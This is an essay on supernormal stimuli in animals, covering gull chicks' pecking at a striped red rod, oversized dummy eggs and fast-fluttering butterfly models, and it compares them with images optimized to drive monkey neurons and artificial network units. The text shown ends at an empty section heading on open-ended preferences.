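# Supernormal stimuli in animals and optimized images that exceed natural responses

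## Supernormal stimuli, optimized images and the comparison between them

A supernormal stimulus draws a stronger response from an animal than the natural object the response evolved for. The standard example comes from the herring gull. A newly hatched chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, which prompts the parent to regurgitate food. In the mid-twentieth century, the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen found that chicks peck more at a thin red rod with white bands than at an accurate model of a gull's head.

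Neuroscientists have since reported a similar effect in the brain. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) recorded from a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex while a computer program altered pictures over successive generations to increase the neuron's firing. Two days later, they compared the synthetic pictures with 2,550 natural images. The synthetic pictures from late generations, which showed a brown shape topped by a smaller pinkish patch with dark spots, drew the strongest responses.

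An optimized image is the product of a search for the input that makes a chosen detector respond most. A detector here is anything whose response grows with the presence of some feature, such as the mechanism behind a chick's pecking, a neuron, a unit (one artificial neuron in a network) or a trained model that outputs scores. Several researchers have called optimized images "super stimuli", and a few have explicitly linked them to Tinbergen's gulls.

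### Sign stimuli and releasing mechanisms

Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology (the biological study of behaviour), argued in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948) that innate behaviour is always a reaction to a few parts of a situation, which he called sign stimuli. The animal ignores the rest, even when its sense organs register it perfectly well. Since different reactions respond to different sign stimuli, he inferred that each depends on its own mechanism in the central nervous system, the innate releasing mechanism.

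The evidence came largely from experiments with dummies. Male sticklebacks, small fish that turn red underneath in the breeding season, attacked crude models with red bellies far more intensely than models without red, and a lifelike shape added little or nothing. The ornithologist David Lack found that territorial robins attacked a tuft of red feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. A female stickleback follows a male into the nest in response to what she sees, but lays her eggs in response to his prodding, and a trembling glass rod works just as well. Tinbergen therefore insisted that a releasing mechanism belongs to a reaction and not to an object. The female has separate mechanisms for following and for laying, which the same male sets off in turn, and no general mechanism for detecting males.

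Sign stimuli are few, but they are not always simple. A stickleback model with a red back has much less effect than one with a red belly, so the position of the red matters. Tinbergen and Konrad Lorenz made a cardboard silhouette that looked like a short-necked hawk when it moved one way and a long-necked goose when it moved the other. Young turkeys fled only when it looked like a hawk.

The effects of different cues also add up. Male grayling butterflies rarely pursued a pale butterfly dummy that glided, and painting it dark increased pursuits as much as making it flutter did. Tinbergen adopted the name "rule of heterogeneous summation" for this effect, and compared it to several stimuli pouring into one reservoir whose level alone sets the strength of the reaction. Since this model doesn't limit the level to what a real animal can produce, a dummy that exaggerates one cue might fill the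 reservoir further than the natural object can. In the 1948 paper, though, Tinbergen treated the live animal as the optimum against which an experimenter should measure every dummy, and he did not use the word "supernormal". The word appears as a section heading in his book *The Study of Instinct* (1951). The blog post Isegoria's *Human beings are susceptible to supernormal stimuli, too* quotes his description of supernormal dummies as "even more effective than the natural situation".

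Later authors have not always defined the term in the same way. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant*, a study of a jellyfish whose glowing lures draw in young fish, describes supernormal stimuli as exaggerated versions of sign stimuli. That defines the term by the stimulus, while Tinbergen's phrase defines it by the response. The two definitions don't always cover the same cases. An animal may ignore an exaggerated cue, and a dummy may draw a stronger response than the natural object without exaggerating anything, by combining cues of ordinary strength that never occur together in nature. The definition by response is safer because an experimenter can measure the response without first deciding which cue matters.

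The observations have held up better than the theory behind the term. Beer (2020) recounts in *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct* that critics objected to the assumption of innateness and to the physiology of Tinbergen's model of instinct, and that Tinbergen conceded much of this. His concessions do not affect the finding that a dummy can elicit a stronger response than the natural stimulus.

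### Preferred stimuli and activation maximization

A neuron's response to a picture is its rate of firing. Ponce and colleagues counted the electrical spikes between 70 and 200 milliseconds after an image appeared and subtracted the background rate. A unit in an artificial network instead computes a number, its activation, which Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, treat as similar to a firing rate. They also state the assumption behind most of this research, which is that neurons are feature detectors and their activity indicates how far their feature is present. For example, a cell in the first visual area of the cortex might fire most for edges at 45 degrees. Such an edge is the cell's "preferred stimulus", which means only that it evokes the strongest response.

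Finding the preferred stimulus is harder than defining it. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white, allows about 10^3010 different images, and an experimenter can typically show between a hundred and ten thousand before losing a stable recording. For decades, researchers therefore relied on intuition to choose candidates such as bars, gratings, hands and faces, an approach that can miss many effective stimuli. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a single neuron that might respond robustly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

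Activation maximization replaces the hand-picked list with a search. If f(x) is the detector's response to image x, the aim is to find

x* = argmax f(x),

the image for which f is largest. In an artificial network every connection is known, so a program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the activation, change all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeat. Ordinary training uses the same calculus to adjust the network's connections while the images stay fixed. Here the connections stay fixed and the image changes.

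Nobody can calculate such a gradient for a living brain. Xiao and Kreiman's method, XDream, works without one by using an image generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture. The program shows a batch of generated pictures and records the response to each. It then keeps and recombines the lists that produced the strongest responses, adds random mutations and generates the next batch. The only information it uses about the detector is how strongly it responded. However, the search finds only the best image it reaches within the generator's range. Ponce and colleagues say they do not know whether they found the optimum for any cell, or whether a single optimum exists.

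### Who compared the two, and how

In January 2019, in a preprint of the monkey study entitled *Evolving super stimuli for real neurons using deep generative networks*, Ponce and colleagues suggested that they might have produced images "more effective for a particular neuron than anything the animal would ever encounter". They had compared the images with a few thousand natural pictures at most, far fewer than a monkey encounters. Margaret Livingstone, the senior author, was more careful in Medical Xpress' *These trippy images were designed by AI to super-stimulate monkey neurons* (2019), where she compared the images with "any natural stimulus we could guess at".

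In the preprint, Ponce and colleagues propose that neurons respond along abstract axes that distinguish things in the environment from one another, and not to the things themselves. This is not Tinbergen's explanation, and the preprint's main reference list contains none of his work. Livingstone put the idea more plainly in Discover's *A Monkey Brain and an AI Teamed Up*, saying that many neurons may code for things nobody ever sees, because they code for how things differ from everything else. She also told Yong (2019), in *AI Evolved These Creepy Images to Please a Monkey's Brain*, that face-selective cells respond more to caricatures than to real faces, and wondered whether this explains gargoyles and leprechauns. The idea would be familiar to an ethologist, though it came from work on face cells.

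Xiao and Kreiman define a super stimulus as an optimized image with a relative activation above 1. Relative activation is the activation that the image produces in a unit, divided by the highest activation that any of 1,431,167 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, produces in the same unit. For one unit, the optimized image produced an activation of 72.42 and the best photograph produced 40.55, which gives a relative activation of about 1.8. This definition is clear and easy to reproduce, but it differs from the ethologists' concept. Tinbergen compared a dummy with the object that the behaviour is for, whereas Xiao and Kreiman compare an image with the photograph in a finite natural reference set that activates the unit most. The unit's response need not be "for" that photograph in any sense.

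Evans was the first of these authors to base an argument on the analogy. In *Sensory Optimization*, he asks how people came to make and understand stylized pictures (Evans, 2019). Networks trained only to label photographs yield art-like images under activation maximization. Evans describes these images as "like the superstimuli studied in animal behavior research", meaning simplified inputs that differ from the training data and cause intense activation. He proposes that artists carried out a slower version of the same search by trial and error on their own visual systems, so art needed no special instinct or learned visual code. He takes the likeness between dummies and optimized images as given, and for the ethology he relies on an encyclopedia article and a 1999 essay on art by Vilayanur Ramachandran and William Hirstein. He concedes that people may have no access to how strongly a feature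 is active in their own brains, and suggests that they judge something related, such as how typical a face or an ear looks.

Bhalla (2022), in *Face neurons and super-normal stimuli*, comments on a study by Bardon and colleagues of cells that fire strongly for faces. These cells might encode faces as a category, or some combination of visual features that faces happen to contain. Weak responses to round objects can't settle the question, because a defender of face cells can call a round object a degraded face. But if a stimulus that is not a face drove a cell as strongly as a face does, or more strongly, that would show the cell responds to features and not to "faceness". Bhalla's model for such a stimulus comes from Tinbergen's finding that gull chicks peck harder at a stick with an exaggerated red dot than at a parent's bill.

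Bardon and colleagues used XDream to make the images and asked people what they saw. In one test, people found the images no more face-like than pictures of dogs. When asked for a single word, they answered "face" about 4 per cent of the time, which is low but above chance. Bhalla notes two weaknesses: the neurons belonged to monkeys while the judges were human, and perception depends on networks of cells rather than on a single cell.

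The argument counts against the view that these cells fire only for faces. The cells could still serve to signal faces, with the synthetic image setting off a false alarm. Similarly, the chick's pecking responds to redness and contrast, but pecking exists because it gets food from parents. A super stimulus directly shows only what triggers a response, not what function the response serves.

Ponce and colleagues, like Xiao and Kreiman, only use the same term as the ethologists, whereas Evans and Bhalla's conclusions depend on the analogy with supernormal stimuli.

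### Four claims

The comparison between supernormal stimuli and optimized images can explain something only if they have more in common than producing stronger responses than natural stimuli. The comparison involves four claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

1. The detector responds to a few partial cues. The best evidence is a pair of dummies that differ in one cue only, since Tinbergen showed that a reaction can survive the loss of a cue that normally contributes to it. Lack's feather tuft is a strong case. The claim fails where the response collapses once the rest of the object is missing or rearranged, or where the optimized image turns out to be a faithful picture of the whole object.

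2. The detector's response keeps rising outside the range it normally meets. To show this an experimenter needs a graded series that runs past the natural extreme, with the response still climbing. A peak inside the natural range counts against it. One spectacular dummy is weak evidence, because it may owe its effect to an unusual mixture of ordinary cues. A thin reference set can also create a false excess: Ponce and colleagues had a recording site that fired slightly more for photographs of a familiar caretaker in mask and gown than for its own synthetic images, and without those photographs the synthetic images would have come out on top.

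3. The response rises there because selection or training never penalized it. This is a claim about history, and no measurement of the finished detector can establish it alone. It gains support if such stimuli were absent or harmless while the detector took shape, and more if adding them, with a cost attached, brings the response down. An engineer can retrain a network in this way; nobody can rerun the evolution of gulls. The rival explanation is that the history actively favoured the excess. A detector that must tell two things apart may do better by responding more the further a stimulus lies from the wrong one, and the axes that Ponce and colleagues propose would fit this account at least as well.

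4. A response obtained there no longer carries its usual meaning. The chick's peck at a rod brings no food, and that case is easy because everyone agrees what pecking is for. With a neuron the test requires some independent account of what its firing normally indicates, which is exactly what Bhalla and the defenders of face cells disagree about. There is also evidence on the other side. Ponce and colleagues found that natural images resembling a cell's synthetic image, as an artificial network measures resemblance, drew stronger responses from that cell than dissimilar ones did. Even an image far outside the monkey's experience thus told them something true about how the cell responds to ordinary pictures.

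## Gull chicks and the striped red rod

In 1937 the ornithologist Friedrich Goethe offered herring gull chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with the natural red patch on its lower bill and one whose patch he had painted yellow. Two chicks from a nest pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other. Tinbergen, reviewing this work in 1948, accepted that the patch mattered but wanted other colours and other positions on the bill tested. He and his colleague A. C. Perdeck published a much fuller study in 1950.

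Their method needed little equipment, and Hailman copied it for another species in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* (1962). He held a painted cardboard head in front of a chick, moved it slightly and counted the pecks for one minute. He showed the models in random order because chicks lose interest during a session. An experimenter can change one feature of the model at a time to find out which features the pecking depends on.

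Tinbergen and Perdeck found that herring gull chicks pecked as readily at a bill on a misshapen head, or with no head behind it, as at a bill on a normal head. Some changes made a model more effective than a faithful copy. Chicks preferred a bill with a small bump to a plain one, and they pecked more at a bill that was unnaturally long and thin. The most effective object was the striped red rod, which looked little like a bill and had three white bands close to its pointed end.

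Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the rod's advantage statistically. Ross-Smith (2009) reports firmer figures for a close relative, the lesser black-backed gull, in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*. She worked on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel, and hatched eggs in an incubator so that the chicks had never seen a parent. In one experiment, 31 of these chicks averaged 21.7 pecks in 30 seconds at the rod and 17.1 at a flat card head, a difference of about 27 per cent. The card is a reasonable substitute for a gull, because in separate tests on chicks from nests she found no overall difference in pecking between a card head, a three-dimensional model and a real adult's head.

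### The colour of the patch

The best-known result of the gull experiments is that chicks prefer a red patch to one of any other colour. But when Tinbergen first presented chicks with yellow-billed models that had patches of various colours, they pecked most at the black one. He published these figures in 1948 in the Dutch nature magazine *De Levende Natuur*. He later blamed the experiment's design, because the chicks had seen the red-patched model more often than any other and so had more opportunity to tire of it. After he adjusted the figures to allow for this, red ranked first.

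Later accounts left out the adjustment. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, recounts that ten Cate compared Tinbergen's data sheets, which had stayed at the university, with the published versions. In a 2009 essay, ten Cate concluded that successive accounts had moved further from the data, including on when and how Tinbergen did the experiment. One example is Tinbergen's *Zilvermeeuwennieuws* ("Herring gull news"), a later article for the same Dutch magazine. It cites the 1948 article for the finding that begging chicks tend to peck at all red objects, and doesn't mention the black patch at that point. Textbooks simplified the result further. Macmillan's *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment* calls the red dot "necessary" for pecking, although Goethe's chicks had pecked 26 times at a bill without one.

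Tinbergen never ran the experiment that would have justified his correction, but ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues ran it in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009). They first repeated the original procedure with replicas of the original models, showing the red-patched model more often than the others, and it again failed to rank first. When they showed every model equally often, the red-patched model ranked first and the others kept the same order. The chicks' interest in the red-patched model had also fallen disproportionately when they saw it more often, as Tinbergen had supposed.

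So his guess about the chicks was right, but he had reported a corrected result as though he had observed it. The correction concerns only the colour of the patch. The rod's advantage over a model head is a separate finding, which Ross-Smith's replication supports. Still, the episode shows how easily the presentation schedule can change a peck count, a problem that recurs in her data.

### Adding the cues together

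Heterogeneous summation, the rule that different cues contribute separately to one total, offers a simple explanation of how a rod could draw more pecks than a head. Suppose, for illustration, that the shape of a bill adds 6 pecks, a small red patch 3 and a sharp boundary between colours 2. A parent's bill with all three would draw 11. A rod gets nothing for shape, but if redness all over adds 6 and several sharp boundaries add 8, it would draw 14. The chick needs no special preference for rods, because the rod's colour and boundaries add more than the parent's three cues combined, and the absence of a parent subtracts nothing.

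Real chicks' responses do not always add in this way. Hailman's ten laughing gull chicks averaged 7.1 pecks a minute at a bill without a head and 1.1 at a head without a bill. The head and bill together drew 19.2 pecks a minute, more than twice the sum of the two separate rates. But Ross-Smith cites two studies from the 1980s, on laughing gulls and American herring gulls, in which the responses to separate features of the head added up to the response to the whole head.

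She applied the same test to the rod, which is longer and thinner than an ordinary bill, red all over, and striped. In one experiment she added just one of these four cues to each card head. In another she added three, leaving out a different one from each model. Each experiment used 22 incubator-hatched chicks, and every chick also saw the ordinary head and the complete rod. The table gives the average number of pecks in 30 seconds.

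| Cue | Head with only this cue added | Head with the other three cues added |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 11.05 | 18.86 |
| Thinness | 10.50 | 22.27 |
| Red bill | 13.94 | 17.64 |
| White stripes | 17.09 | 14.05 |
| *Ordinary head, for comparison* | 10.41 | 20.09 |
| *Striped red rod, for comparison* | 20.91 | 21.95 |

The stripes clearly matter most. Adding them alone raised pecking by almost 7, and leaving them out produced the least effective model in the second experiment. Redness probably comes next, though its effect when added alone was not statistically significant. Length and thinness added almost nothing by themselves. The importance of the stripes is hard to reconcile with the usual description of the rod as an exaggerated bill, because no large white-headed gull has white stripes on its bill.

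In the first experiment, the four separate gains add up to 10.95 pecks, very close to the rod's actual advantage of 10.50 pecks over the ordinary head. Some of this agreement must be luck. Each gain has a standard error of 1.44 pecks, so the total could easily be off by several pecks.

The second experiment does not fit the rule. If gains added, a long, thin, red bill without stripes should have drawn about 4 more pecks than the ordinary head, but it drew 6 fewer. The ordinary head scored 20.09, almost double its score in the first experiment, and the rod did not beat it by a statistically significant margin. Ross-Smith suggests that a series made up largely of very attractive models raised the chicks' general level of pecking, and that a model with enough of the rod's features brings a chick close to its maximum. A maximum would explain why so many scores were close to 20, but not why three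 cues that did not reduce pecking separately did so when combined. Addition is a fair first approximation for these chicks, but the effect of a cue also depends on what accompanies it and on what the chick has recently seen.

Strengthening a cue does not always increase pecking either. Ross-Smith showed 54 chicks striped rods of seven diameters, from 1 to 12 millimetres. Pecking peaked at about 18.6 for rods 3 to 4.5 millimetres thick and fell to 13.3 for the thinnest and 15.7 for the thickest. She scaled the stripes with the rods, so thickness may not be the only cause. But when she varied the stripes on card strips of constant width, the chicks again tended to favour stripes 2 to 3 millimetres wide. They strongly preferred three stripes to none, but showed no consistent preference between three stripes and stripes along the whole length.

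### Why the rod works

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod resembled a parent's bill as a newly hatched chick first sees it. A gull's bill is narrower from side to side than from top to bottom, so a chick crouching underneath would see a long, thin shape with the red patch stretched into a narrow mark. On this view, the rod exaggerates how the bill looks to the chick, and experimenters had missed the likeness because they drew their model heads in profile.

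Ross-Smith tested the idea by painting a card to look like the underside of an adult's head, with a red mark 3 millimetres wide and 15 long. If the rod drew more pecks because it looked like a head seen from below, this card should also have drawn more than the profile. The 31 chicks gave it 16.2 pecks in 30 seconds, against 17.1 for the profile and 21.7 for the rod. The difference between the two heads could easily have been due to chance.

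Other facts count against the explanation. Tinbergen and Perdeck argued that the view from below mattered only at the first feeding, yet in this experiment the rod's advantage grew as the chicks got older. Ross-Smith also points out that chicks of several gull species that lack a red patch respond supernormally to such dummies, and that the theory doesn't explain the white stripes, which Tinbergen and Perdeck had said only added contrast. One small result favours their explanation. Chicks directed 19 per cent of their pecks away from the patch on the profile but only 11 per cent on the underside, so they may be better prepared to aim from below. That would help them hit the patch, but it wouldn't explain why they peck harder at a rod.

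Ross-Smith favours the explanation that the rod resembles food. In the first week after hatching, adult gulls of several species bring their chicks more soft-bodied prey, such as worms and small fish. She and an earlier observer on Flat Holm found reddish, segmented ragworms in what young chicks had eaten. A thin red object with pale bands looks more like a ragworm than a gull. In her feeding tests, chicks chose items that shared the rod's stripes, colour and thinness. An older experiment she describes also supports this explanation. Researchers offered hand-reared chicks of two gull species two foods they had never eaten, and most of those given the chance chose worms.

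This account does not easily explain the number of stripes. A worm has far more than three segments, so we might expect a chick looking for worms to prefer the fully striped card. Ross-Smith replies that parents regurgitate prey in a tangled mass, in which a chick may see only a few segments at a time. This is possible, but she proposed it after seeing the result, and she could have explained a preference for many stripes just as easily.

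Chicks do not peck at everything that looks like food. Hailman gave laughing gull chicks a detailed model head with simulated white food in its bill, and they averaged 1.9 pecks a minute, compared with 23.3 for the same head without food. The model with food seemed to frighten them, and they often turned away and tried to hide. But black-headed gull chicks pecked more when another researcher added food of the same red as the bill. If chicks hatch with an image of food, it must be fairly specific. Quine and Cullen (1964), in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns*, found that tern chicks pecked more at red, blue and silver than at five other colours. Silver would match a small fish better than a parent's red bill, but the response to blue is harder to explain.

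Delius and Thompson report in *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks* (1970) that chicks are drawn most to red and blue light and least to green, even though a gull's eye is most sensitive to green. They call the function of the blue preference "mysterious" and note that it might even harm a chick on a cliff above the sea.

Such preferences make a third explanation plausible, that the response to the rod is a by-product of how the chick's nervous system works. Selection shaped that system with a limited range of objects, and a new object may happen to excite it more than any of them did. Ross-Smith takes this view from Ramachandran, whose essay on art Evans used, and says her experiments cannot rule it out. She notes that the best rod diameter and the best stripe width are both near 3 millimetres, and wonders whether the chick's visual system is tuned to objects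 of about that size. The weakness of the by-product account is that almost any preference would fit it. It would be somewhat more convincing if someone could use the measured tuning of the visual cells to predict which new dummies a chick will favour.

The food and by-product explanations can both be partly true. Selection for finding worms could have given chicks a preference for thin, red, banded objects, which a painted knitting needle could then trigger by accident.

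### Begging or feeding

Chicks peck at a bill to beg and at food to eat, so counting pecks does not show whether a chick is begging or feeding. Ross-Smith recalls an observation by Michael Conover and Don Miller, who published a study of gull chicks' pecking in 1981. Their chicks peeped when they saw models resembling real heads, but were relatively silent when they pecked vigorously at rods. Conover and Miller concluded that chicks call near a parent, and that the quieter chicks had taken the rod for food.

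If so, the usual comparison is between two different responses: begging, whose natural object is the parent's bill, and feeding, whose natural object is something like a ragworm. The rod would be supernormal only if chicks pecked at it more than at a ragworm. Drawing more pecks than a cardboard gull would show only that chicks peck faster at food than at parents. This follows from Tinbergen's own principle that a releasing mechanism belongs to a reaction and not to an object.

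The same principle also suggests a different reading of the silence. Pecking and calling may be separate reactions with separate cues, just as a female stickleback follows a male in response to one cue and lays her eggs in response to another. A rod could supply the cues for begging pecks but lack whatever prompts the call, perhaps the outline of a head. In that case, the chick's silent pecking would still be begging. To decide between these readings, an experimenter would need to record more than pecks, for example whether the chick tries to grasp and swallow the rod, or whether a recent meal reduces its pecking at rods and at heads equally.

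There may also be no sharp division between begging pecks and feeding pecks. A newly hatched chick needs to peck at its parent's bill and, moments later, at the food that appears there. One mechanism that responds to redness, contrast and narrow shapes could serve both purposes. Ross-Smith found that objects placed in the tips of a model's bill readily drew pecks away from the red patch, which is what such a mechanism would produce. The rod would then be supernormal compared with the bill, but perhaps not compared with a worm. The rod draws more pecking than a parent's head does, but until someone separates the two kinds of peck, the claim that it draws more begging remains unproven.

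Despite this uncertainty, gull chicks are good evidence that the detector responds to a few partial cues. Herring gull chicks ignored the head, and when Ross-Smith scrambled the bill's features, nine chicks did not significantly change their pecking. Laughing gull chicks are a partial exception, since they pecked the bill less than half as often when the head was removed.

There is weaker evidence that the response keeps rising as a stimulus moves further outside the natural range. White stripes are unlike anything on the parent's bill, and they do increase pecking, but the increase stops at a few stripes of moderate width, and rods can be too thin. The response to colour also seems to level off. When Delius and Thompson let chicks approach lighted panels, a tenfold change in the brightness of red light did not significantly change how often the chicks chose it. Delius and Thompson suggest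 that the response to red saturates even in dim light. The rod's effect seems to come more from a good combination of cues than from an extreme value of any one cue.

The by-product account fits the claim that selection never acted against the chicks' excess response to the rod, while the food account implies that selection favored much the same response in a different setting. Ross-Smith adds that a parent with a bill as stimulating as the rod might be at a disadvantage, because its chicks would waste energy and be slow to turn from the bill to the food. That would be a reason for gulls not to evolve striped bills, but it would not select against the preference in chicks that never meet such a bill. Because the rod is neither a parent nor food, the claim that the response loses its usual meaning holds on either reading of the peck.

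## Oversized eggs and fast-flickering wings

The striped rod differs from a gull's bill in several ways at once, so it is poorly suited to testing what happens when a single cue exceeds its natural range. Eggs and wingbeats are better for this because an experimenter can make a dummy egg larger, or flap a dummy butterfly's wings faster, without changing anything else.

### Eggs that are too large

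Tinbergen describes the best-known example in *The Study of Instinct*. He offered incubating oystercatchers, wading birds that nest on the ground, an egg of their own size, one the size of a herring gull's and one twice as large as the gull's. They mostly chose the largest. They also preferred a clutch of five eggs to their usual three. Three sizes are too few to show how the preference changed with size or where it would have stopped.

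Gerard Baerends, a former pupil of Tinbergen's, and his colleague Rudolf Drent led a Groningen group that measured more of the curve in herring gulls. The group studied the species for twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974, as Ruwet (1999) recounts in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*. Herring gulls roll displaced eggs back into the nest, so the group put two dummy eggs on the nest rim and noted which one the bird retrieved.

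Delius (1984) summarizes the results in a review of *The Herring Gull and its Egg*, the monograph that Baerends and Drent edited in 1982. The dummies ranged from half to twice the length and breadth of a normal egg, or from an eighth to eight times its volume. The larger the dummy, the more likely a gull was to retrieve it. The gulls also had a weaker tendency to favour eggs of normal size, which the Groningen group, after watching the birds, attributed to fear of the larger dummies. If they were right, the retrieval counts reflect both attraction and fear, and attraction may increase more steeply with size than the counts suggest.

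The gulls slightly preferred normally proportioned models to unusually broad or long ones, unless the odd-shaped models were large enough to compensate. Their preference was therefore still rising at the largest sizes tested, but peaked near the natural value for shape. They also preferred green dummies to brown ones, although brown is closer to the color of most real eggs, and liked many small, dark speckles on a light background.

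One dummy that combined these preferences was clearly supernormal compared with real eggs. It was green, densely speckled and 50% larger than a real egg in each dimension. The group had designed its standard dummies to imitate real eggs, but they did worse than real eggs, and Delius complains that the book never adequately explains why. The supernormal dummy had to overcome this disadvantage, which makes the result stronger. But its colour and speckling were unusual too, so its success does not prove that extra size alone would beat a real egg.

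Delius also found the group's procedure, which its members compared to playing chess with the gulls, hard to replicate and apparently rather arbitrary. Popular accounts have again simplified the findings. The University of Groningen's *eieren van baerends*, a page about some two hundred of the dummies, describes the gulls as uninterested in colour, but the monograph reports that the gulls ranked five colours and that the lowest-ranked ones made them stop incubating.

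### Wings that beat too fast

Male silver-washed fritillaries, large orange woodland butterflies, patrol for females and fly at other butterflies to investigate them. *Butterflies as Signal Receivers* (Freeman, 1998) describes a long series of experiments on these males that the German zoologist Dietrich Magnus published in 1958. Magnus moved models on a rotating arm in the field and recorded which ones attracted wild males. Males preferred larger models, but the model's shape made little difference.

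The males also preferred faster fluttering, up to 40 cycles a second, the limit of the device. Magnus then built another device that spun a model around its own axis. Attraction rose with speed up to 50 revolutions a second, but the males ignored the model above that. He assumed that their eyes could no longer separate the flashes, so the wings merged into a steady blur. Skippers, another family of butterflies, still approached when the model spun much faster, and many died when they hit the apparatus.

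*Uncertainty about flying conspecifics causes territorial contests of the Old World swallowtail* gives about 13 wingbeats a second for another large butterfly. If a female fritillary flaps at a similar rate, the males preferred a flutter about three times the natural rate. Results from the second device are harder to interpret because a flat model may show a coloured face twice in each turn, in which case 50 revolutions would produce 100 flashes.

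These counts don't separate preference from visibility. Males may notice a large or rapidly flickering model from further away, so more of them would approach it even if a male who saw both models clearly would have no preference between them.

### Staddon's argument

Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, offered an explanation that does not require an evolved taste for exaggeration. Applied to the gull, the explanation is that pebbles and other small objects often lie near a nest, and a gull that retrieves and incubates one wastes effort, so selection weakens the response to small objects. Egg-shaped objects much larger than an egg hardly ever lie beside a nest, so a tendency to retrieve them does no harm and selection does not weaken it.

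The invented figures below show how the frequency of a mistake matters as much as its cost.

| Size relative to a normal egg | Encounters per 1,000 | Cost of each retrieval | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Normal | 950 | None; saves an egg | None |
| One and a half times | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Twice | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Retrieving the giant egg would be the most expensive mistake in the table, but it has no effect on selection.

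This explains why nothing reduces the response to large eggs, but not why gulls respond more strongly to them than to normal eggs. Explaining that requires a further assumption, that an animal's response changes gradually with size. If selection weakens the response to small objects, the response will rise with size and may keep rising past the normal egg, into sizes that gulls never meet. Trained animals can similarly shift their responses away from a stimulus that brought no reward.

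### Where the costly mistakes lie

If Staddon's argument is right, animals should prefer features that set the right object apart from others they were likely to mistake for it, when such mistakes were harmful. The preference for larger eggs seems to fit, since pebbles turn up in the nests of ring-billed gulls but giant eggs do not. The gulls' preference for shape is bounded, which also fits, since an object can be too long or too broad.

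The harm from choosing a small object is less certain. In *EGG PREDATION IN THE HERRING GULL LARUS-ARGENTATUS*, Brouwer and Spaans (1994) found that nests with small eggs suffered more predation than nests with large ones, mostly by other herring gulls. That might make a large egg more valuable, but a small egg is still the gull's own offspring, and leaving it outside the nest would be worse. Delius thinks herring gulls are clearly not under selection for very precise egg recognition, and he finds it surprising that their arbitrary preferences are so definite. If mistakes do little harm, selection would have done little to skew the gulls' response to egg size.

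For the fritillary, the argument holds only if pursuing slow-fluttering objects was the more harmful mistake. Falling leaves might be such objects, but smaller butterflies tend to beat their wings faster, so some wrong targets flutter quickly.

Colour gives a clearer test of Staddon's argument, and the result goes against it. Male fritillaries are a brighter orange than females, so a male that prefers extra-bright orange will often fly at another male. On his argument, males should prefer duller orange if such mistakes reduce their fitness. Freeman pinned a dead male and a dead female half a metre apart in a wood near Winchester. Wild males approached the dead male 24 times and the female 8 times.

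Some of those approaches may have been challenges to a rival. But the males landed after only 4 of their 24 approaches to the male and 6 of their 8 approaches to the female, probably because they detected the female's scent at close range. A mistaken approach may therefore waste only a few seconds. Other butterflies make the same mistake. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies*, a review of such experiments, lists several in which males responded equally to male and female specimens.

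Green bottle flies would allow a better test for flicker. *How flies are flirting on the fly* reports how often light flashes off their wings, measured from high-speed film. The rate was about 179 flashes a second for young females, which the males seek, 212 for young males, 235 for old females and 266 for old males. If Staddon's argument is right, males should prefer flashes slower than 179 a second, because all the wrong targets flash faster. If rapid flicker simply excites a fly's nervous system more, they should prefer faster flashes.

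### By-products and sensory biases

Other explanations start from the animal's senses. Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, describe each stimulus by how strongly it activates each receptor cell. To find the overlap between two stimuli, they multiply the activations cell by cell and add the products. If s+ is a stimulus that draws a strong response and s− one that draws a weak response, they rank the response to any new stimulus s by

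d(s) = s·s+ − s·s−.

If a dull egg activates a single receptor to 0.4 and a bright egg, the correct one, activates it to 0.6, each egg can be scored as its activation times 0.6 minus its activation times 0.4. The dull egg then scores 0.08 and the bright egg 0.12. A still brighter dummy, with an activation of 0.9, scores 0.18. This stronger response to the dummy is a by-product of telling two ordinary eggs apart and requires no selection of its own.

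This model produces the asymmetry that Staddon's argument requires, and the direction of the preference depends on where the wrong object lies relative to the right one. If the dull egg were the right one, the ranking would reverse. Ghirlanda and Enquist note that herring gulls consistently chose the lighter of two grey dummies but did not reliably prefer a white dummy to darker ones.

The formula explains preferences for size less well. A larger egg covers more receptors rather than stimulating the same ones more strongly, and receptors that neither s+ nor s− activates add nothing to the score. A giant egg should therefore score the same as a normal one, and the response would level off. Explaining the gulls' rising preference requires a further assumption, such as that later stages of the visual system add up activity over the whole egg.

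According to the sensory-bias account, preferences can arise from properties of the senses or nervous system that evolved for other reasons. Endler and Basolo (1998), in *Sensory ecology, receiver biases and sexual selection*, stress that these properties differ between populations and continue to evolve. Freeman describes one of Basolo's examples, in which female platyfish prefer males with an artificial "sword" on the tail, though males of their own species have none. But biologists disagree about whether the platyfish's ancestors had swords and lost them.

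A general bias should affect more than one kind of behaviour. The Groningen group compared incubation with other activities in gulls and found that the most effective egg features were largely specific to incubation, which counts against a general bias. Fritillaries fit the idea better because they prefer orange in both flowers and mates. However, Freeman measured the electrical output of their retinas and ruled out a bias towards orange in the eye itself. Any such bias must arise further along in the nervous system or come from experience with orange females.

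Freeman also shows how easily researchers can misread a by-product. In 1993 Enquist and Anthony Arak trained small artificial networks to prefer a pattern with six active inputs to one with five, to model how female birds might come to prefer long tails. The networks then accepted new patterns with seven to nine active inputs, including one that looked nothing like the original. Enquist and Arak interpreted this as a bias towards long tails, but Freeman argues that the networks may only have been responding to the number of active inputs.

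### Open-ended and supernormal preferences

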